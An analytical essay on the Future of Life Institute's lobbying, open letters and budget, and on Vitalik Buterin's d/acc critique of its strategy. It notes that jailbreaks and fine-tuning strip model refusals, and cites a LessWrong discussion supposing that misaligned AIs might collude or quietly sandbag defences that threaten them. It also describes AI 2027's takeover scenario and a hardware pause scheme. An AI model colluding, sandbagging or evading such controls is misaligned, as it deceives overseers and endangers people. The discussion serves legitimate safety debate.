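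FLI's main aim in Brussels was to get general-purpose AI into the EU's AI Act. The draft regulated AI mostly by use, for instance in hiring or policing, but a system like GPT-3 has no single use. FLI sent the European Commission recommendations on the problem in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out. FLI kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for their developers. The European Parliament included such requirements in the version it passed in June 2023.

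FLI calls its own role in this "instrumental". It certainly pressed the point early, before most legislators had heard of these systems. But FLI is judging its own influence here, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the Parliament a strong reason of its own to act. FLI probably helped to get the subject considered, and later events probably explain much of what followed. The European advocacy cost little, taking 10% of a $4.4 million activity budget in 2022.

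In March 2023 FLI became famous for an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. FLI claims that the letter "catalyzed a global conversation about AI risk", and it points to hearings in the US Congress and to the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Before the summit, FLI had recommended that governments meet again every six months, and they did schedule follow-ups in South Korea and France. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter.

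FLI's demands later became stronger. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition would have no fixed end date.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 came out of a private meeting that FLI held in New Orleans for about 90 leaders from the left and the right. According to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), the participants didn't learn who else was attending until they arrived. More than 700 public figures signed the declaration. An accompanying campaign, "Protect What's Human", had $8 million for advertising, compared with the $6.3 million FLI spent on everything except grants in 2022.

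### The budget for 2025

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. The audited accounts divide its spending as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Management | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Marketing and communications (included above) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

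Grants took 58% of the 2025 budget, FLI's own programmes 38% and management 4%. FLI's programmes include policy research, education and contests as well as lobbying, and some of the charities it supports are campaigners, so these figures don't show how the budget was divided between research and advocacy. The grant totals may also include money that FLI kept. About $6.5 million of the $9.2 million in grants for 2023 appears to have gone to Lightcone, and so into FLI's own endowment. Lightcone's income for 2022 was too small to include that grant, and FLI's list for 2024 doesn't include it, which suggests that it was made in 2023.

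The growth of public campaigning is easier to see. Spending on marketing and communications rose sixfold in two years, while total spending rose not quite threefold. FLI paid for this with much more money from Lightcone rather than by cutting its grants, which also rose steeply in 2025.

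## Why Buterin now prefers Balvi's approach to FLI's

On 13 March 2026, Buterin explained in a post on X how his approach to existential risk differs from FLI's. He had already told FLI about his disagreements several times. By then he had spent more than two years developing an alternative he calls d/acc, and most of what Balvi funds fits it well.

### What d/acc means

The idea dates from Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thanked Balvi's volunteers and FLI director Jaan Tallinn for comments on that essay. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In his view, technology should keep advancing quickly, but people should put their effort into the kinds that protect better than they attack, without requiring more power for a central authority.

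Buterin thinks free, decentralised and democratic societies do well where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, but that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules or somebody poses as a protector and stays in charge for good. He also thinks a central authority can be the source of the danger, as when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He doesn't want to slow technology in general, because growth has done people a great deal of good and whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead.

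Clean air is probably the best example of d/acc. A filter works as well on a virus nobody has identified yet as on a known one, and it is hard to hurt anyone with a filter. A building's owner can install one without asking permission. Vaccines protect people no matter who makes them, but Buterin objects that the leading projects are proprietary, which he thinks makes the public trust them less. Balvi tries to fix this by requiring grantees to share their work. Secure hardware, meaning chips and devices whose workings outsiders can check, makes it harder for a person or an AI to hack the systems people depend on. It fits d/acc less well than an air filter does, because a computer that nobody can break into also protects criminals.

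Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, put rough numbers on the biological part. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in its worse ending an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin guessed that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5:

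4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He concluded that even measles would stop spreading. One measles case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would barely be enough at the top of that range. Multiplying the factors is also valid only if nearly everyone uses all three measures and their effects don't overlap. But Covid and flu spread much less easily than measles, so a far smaller cut would still be useful.

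### The March 2026 post

Buterin complained that FLI had left its original roadmap, which included work on peace and on helping people find the truth when others want to deceive them. FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. Its reason was that AI was advancing fast and AI companies were lobbying. Fast progress explains why FLI would move money from nuclear weapons to AI, but only the lobbying explains why it chose campaigning over technical research, since research doesn't counter lobbying. Buterin is entitled to be disappointed, but the gift was unconditional, so he has no good case that FLI broke a promise.

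He also objected to FLI's method. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his warning that coordinated political action with large pools of money can "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) adds that he worried about backlash.

This is true of campaigns in general, which makes it a weak argument against any one of them. Buterin wants political results himself. In his reply to *AI 2027* he supported slowing down superintelligent AI, making AI companies more transparent and regulating the most advanced chips by treaty, and somebody has to campaign for those things. The worry is stronger for FLI because nearly all of its income comes from one closely connected endowment, so donors who disliked a campaign could do little to stop it.

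Buterin's most specific criticism of FLI concerned biosafety. By his account, FLI mainly wanted to build guards into AI models and biosynthesis devices (machines that make DNA and other biological material to order) so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "a very fragile solution" because people can get around the guards by tricking a model with a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") or by training it further ("fine-tuning") until it stops refusing.

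Buterin is right that refusals don't stop a capable and determined attacker. But most people who might try to make a biological weapon are not very capable, so safeguards that stop most of them are worth having. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on biological risk from open-weight AI, makes this point about models that companies run on their own computers. It accepts that jailbreaks work, but argues that filters and safety training can stop most unsophisticated users, and that the company can log requests and notice suspicious patterns. Buterin said that FLI should not put all its eggs into this strategy, and someone could agree with that and still want the safeguards.

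### From refusals to a ban on open models

Buterin was more worried about what relying on refusals could lead to. If refusals only work while a company controls the model, a government that depends on them has a reason to stop people from downloading models they can alter. He wrote that this could lead to "let's ban open-source AI", and then to support for "one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance". The rest of the world would then have good reason to treat that company and its backers as enemies.

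People do take the first of these steps. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without oversight, cheaply remove its safety training and train it on biological data. Nobody can monitor or recall the copies. The paper therefore sets out four kinds of action the US government could take, most of them only if it finds the risk unacceptable. The preferred outcome is for safeguards on open models to improve enough that these actions are unnecessary. Buterin starts from the same fact, that fine-tuning removes refusals, but concludes that people should make the world harder to attack.

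Buterin has partly answered the objection. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he argued that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so the spread of AI helps to keep a balance of power. He added that he would "definitely not" call speeding up the most advanced AI good just because the work was open source. His argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of one company or government dominating the rest, but it is less useful against a single terrorist with a downloaded model. For that threat he has to rely on filters, early detection and vaccines, which take years to build and install, whereas a developer can release a model in an afternoon. Until those defences are in place, I think the objection to releasing the most dangerous models is stronger.

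The second step, support for one dominant company, doesn't apply to FLI, because the pause and the prohibition it has called for would bind well-meaning companies too.

### Who gets an exemption

Buterin's remaining argument in March was that technology regulation tends to exempt national security bodies, which often create the risks it is meant to prevent. MEXC reports that his example was pandemic leaks from government laboratories. He may have had Covid in mind, but its origin is still disputed, and in his January 2025 essay he said only that government-funded research "may have been the source". His general point doesn't depend on Covid, because a law that restricts companies but exempts armies could move the most dangerous work to the armies.

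That essay also proposes a rule that would be hard to exempt anyone from. Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer computers. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one army's computers running without keeping everyone else's running too. They could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two by withholding the signatures, while people prepared.

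The design deals with secret exemptions, but a country that makes its own chips could omit the lock from them. Governments would have to agree to the scheme, inspect one another and resist their own militaries, which Buterin expects to push hard for exemptions from any hardware treaty. His solution therefore needs much of the political work that he criticises FLI for doing.

He did praise some of that work. He called the Pro-Human AI Declaration a "very good philosophical path forward" because it united conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders in different countries around keeping humans in charge. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power and wished the organisation well.

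### What if the strongest AI is misaligned?

Buterin said in January 2025 that the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people in AI safety. They argued that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. He accepted that his first essay had no real plan for this. His two answers were the hardware pause and legal liability for harm. Liability could fall on the users and makers of an AI and on the owners of any equipment it hijacks, which would give those owners a reason to secure their machines. He called both answers stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

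A harder problem is that the defences might come from a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo points out that in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The personal AI that Buterin wants people to have as protection against manipulation would therefore not exist. Another commenter, abramdemski, added that the best AIs would all be on the same side and could fail to invent any defence that threatened them, or produce a poor version.

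Tom Davidson, also in the discussion, was more hopeful. He suggested that the staff of an AI company could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get a separate list from human experts. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Davidson also thought that a defender whose AI was six months behind might still succeed, because an attacker would need years to build factories and other physical infrastructure. Kokotajlo feared that six months was too long. He also doubted that staff would agree on which omissions were suspicious, since an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered.

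Buterin's essay contains a partial answer. The defences don't have to guarantee that humans win. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that was already powerful might decide not to risk it. He also listed what the defences need in order to work:

- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once.
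- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks all of this is achievable, partly because good AI tools could let programmers find nearly every serious bug before they release their code. But if every advanced AI is misaligned, the tools that check the code are too. d/acc looks useful where at least one capable group has an AI it can trust and is not too far behind the leader. Where nobody has one, FLI's proposed prohibition is the more direct answer, because it would stop people from building the AI. Buterin doesn't treat defence as a replacement for other approaches. He wrote that alignment research is still good, and that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and even less risky in thirty.

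Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier and that building one dominant AI should not be the only plan.

### Safety-minded companies that race ahead

In November 2026 Buterin returned to the subject to argue against Scott Alexander, a writer he had admired since his teens. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) had criticised a position Alexander named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that safety-minded companies should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If there is no global pause, his Plan C is for the companies that care most about alignment to build up a lead, pause together shortly before superintelligence, and use the lead to make their AI safe. They would release it at the last moment before a careless competitor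 catches up.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says he has only "medium confidence" in his own view and thinks that anyone with more is "totally crazy". He describes two camps. One expects a revolution on the scale of industrialisation, and the natural response to that is to share it with all of humanity. The other thinks an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and the natural response to that is horror that people who believe this are still building it. Buterin doesn't fully side with either camp, but he plainly thinks AI has moved fast. He notes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. This speed makes it harder for him to dismiss FLI's reason for changing its plan.

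Buterin thinks Plan C rests on the same reasoning as a cruder nationalist plan to win the race, namely that we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He tests this reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. Most groups in a serious conflict believe they are right, so a rule that allows the good side to race would in practice allow everyone to. He borrows an argument from an essay in which Alexander himself praised honest debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone.

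EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports the essay's practical objections. Plan C assumes that someone can align a powerful AI and that the leader will keep control under intense pressure. If several laboratories adopt the plan, each may see the others as the threat. Buterin also doubted that the benefits would reach the rest of the world, because the companies' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his alternative as a mix of open models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He suggests, for example, splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds them all.

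*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander wrote that he also wants a mutual pause most of all, but that if bargaining fails, it doesn't follow that the better side should surrender. He added that nobody would tell Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil. Ben Pace answered with a different case, in which a drug cartel is arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He argued that the government should arrest both groups.

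Pace's case seems closer to me. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine if its officers make a technical mistake, but a careful company's superintelligence might do exactly that. However, Alexander is right that if the careful companies quit and the race goes on, the careless ones reach superintelligence with less competition. Which plan is better depends mostly on how much more likely a careful company is to succeed at alignment and on whether quitting would help bring about a pause, and nobody has good numbers for either.

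On this question Buterin is much closer to FLI than his March post suggests, since neither wants a good company to win the race. Buterin presented resigning and speaking out as one option for worried employees, along with moving to purely beneficial work or leaving the field quietly. If many of them spoke out, they would be taking part in the kind of cultural and political action he criticised in March.

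### The ether he set aside in January 2026

Buterin's spending is better evidence of his preferences than his essays. On 30 January 2026 he committed 16,384 ether to open and verifiable technology. The title of ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Allocates $43 Million for Ethereum Development* (2026) is misleading, because the money is for much more than Ethereum. His list includes finance, communications, governance, operating systems, secure hardware and biotechnology, "including both personal and public health". The Block's *Vitalik Buterin commits roughly $45 million in ETH* gives a slightly higher value and says he would finance the projects personally. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, was making cuts at the time, and he took on some special projects as his share of those cuts.

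Unlike in 2021, Buterin used his own money and chose its purpose himself. He chose open technology, and in March he said that a large part of the money was for secure hardware. His list of uses for the money does not include political campaigning or AI alignment research, although it ends with "much more" and he regards secure hardware as a defence against AI. Biotechnology is only one item on the list, and he has not said how much it will get.

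The sum has probably shrunk as well. EconoTimes reported that ether had fallen to about $1,334 by 5 December 2026, so any ether he still held was worth about half of its January value. He was also looking for a secure way to earn staking rewards, which Ethereum pays to people who lock up ether to help run the network, and he planned to spend those on the same projects.
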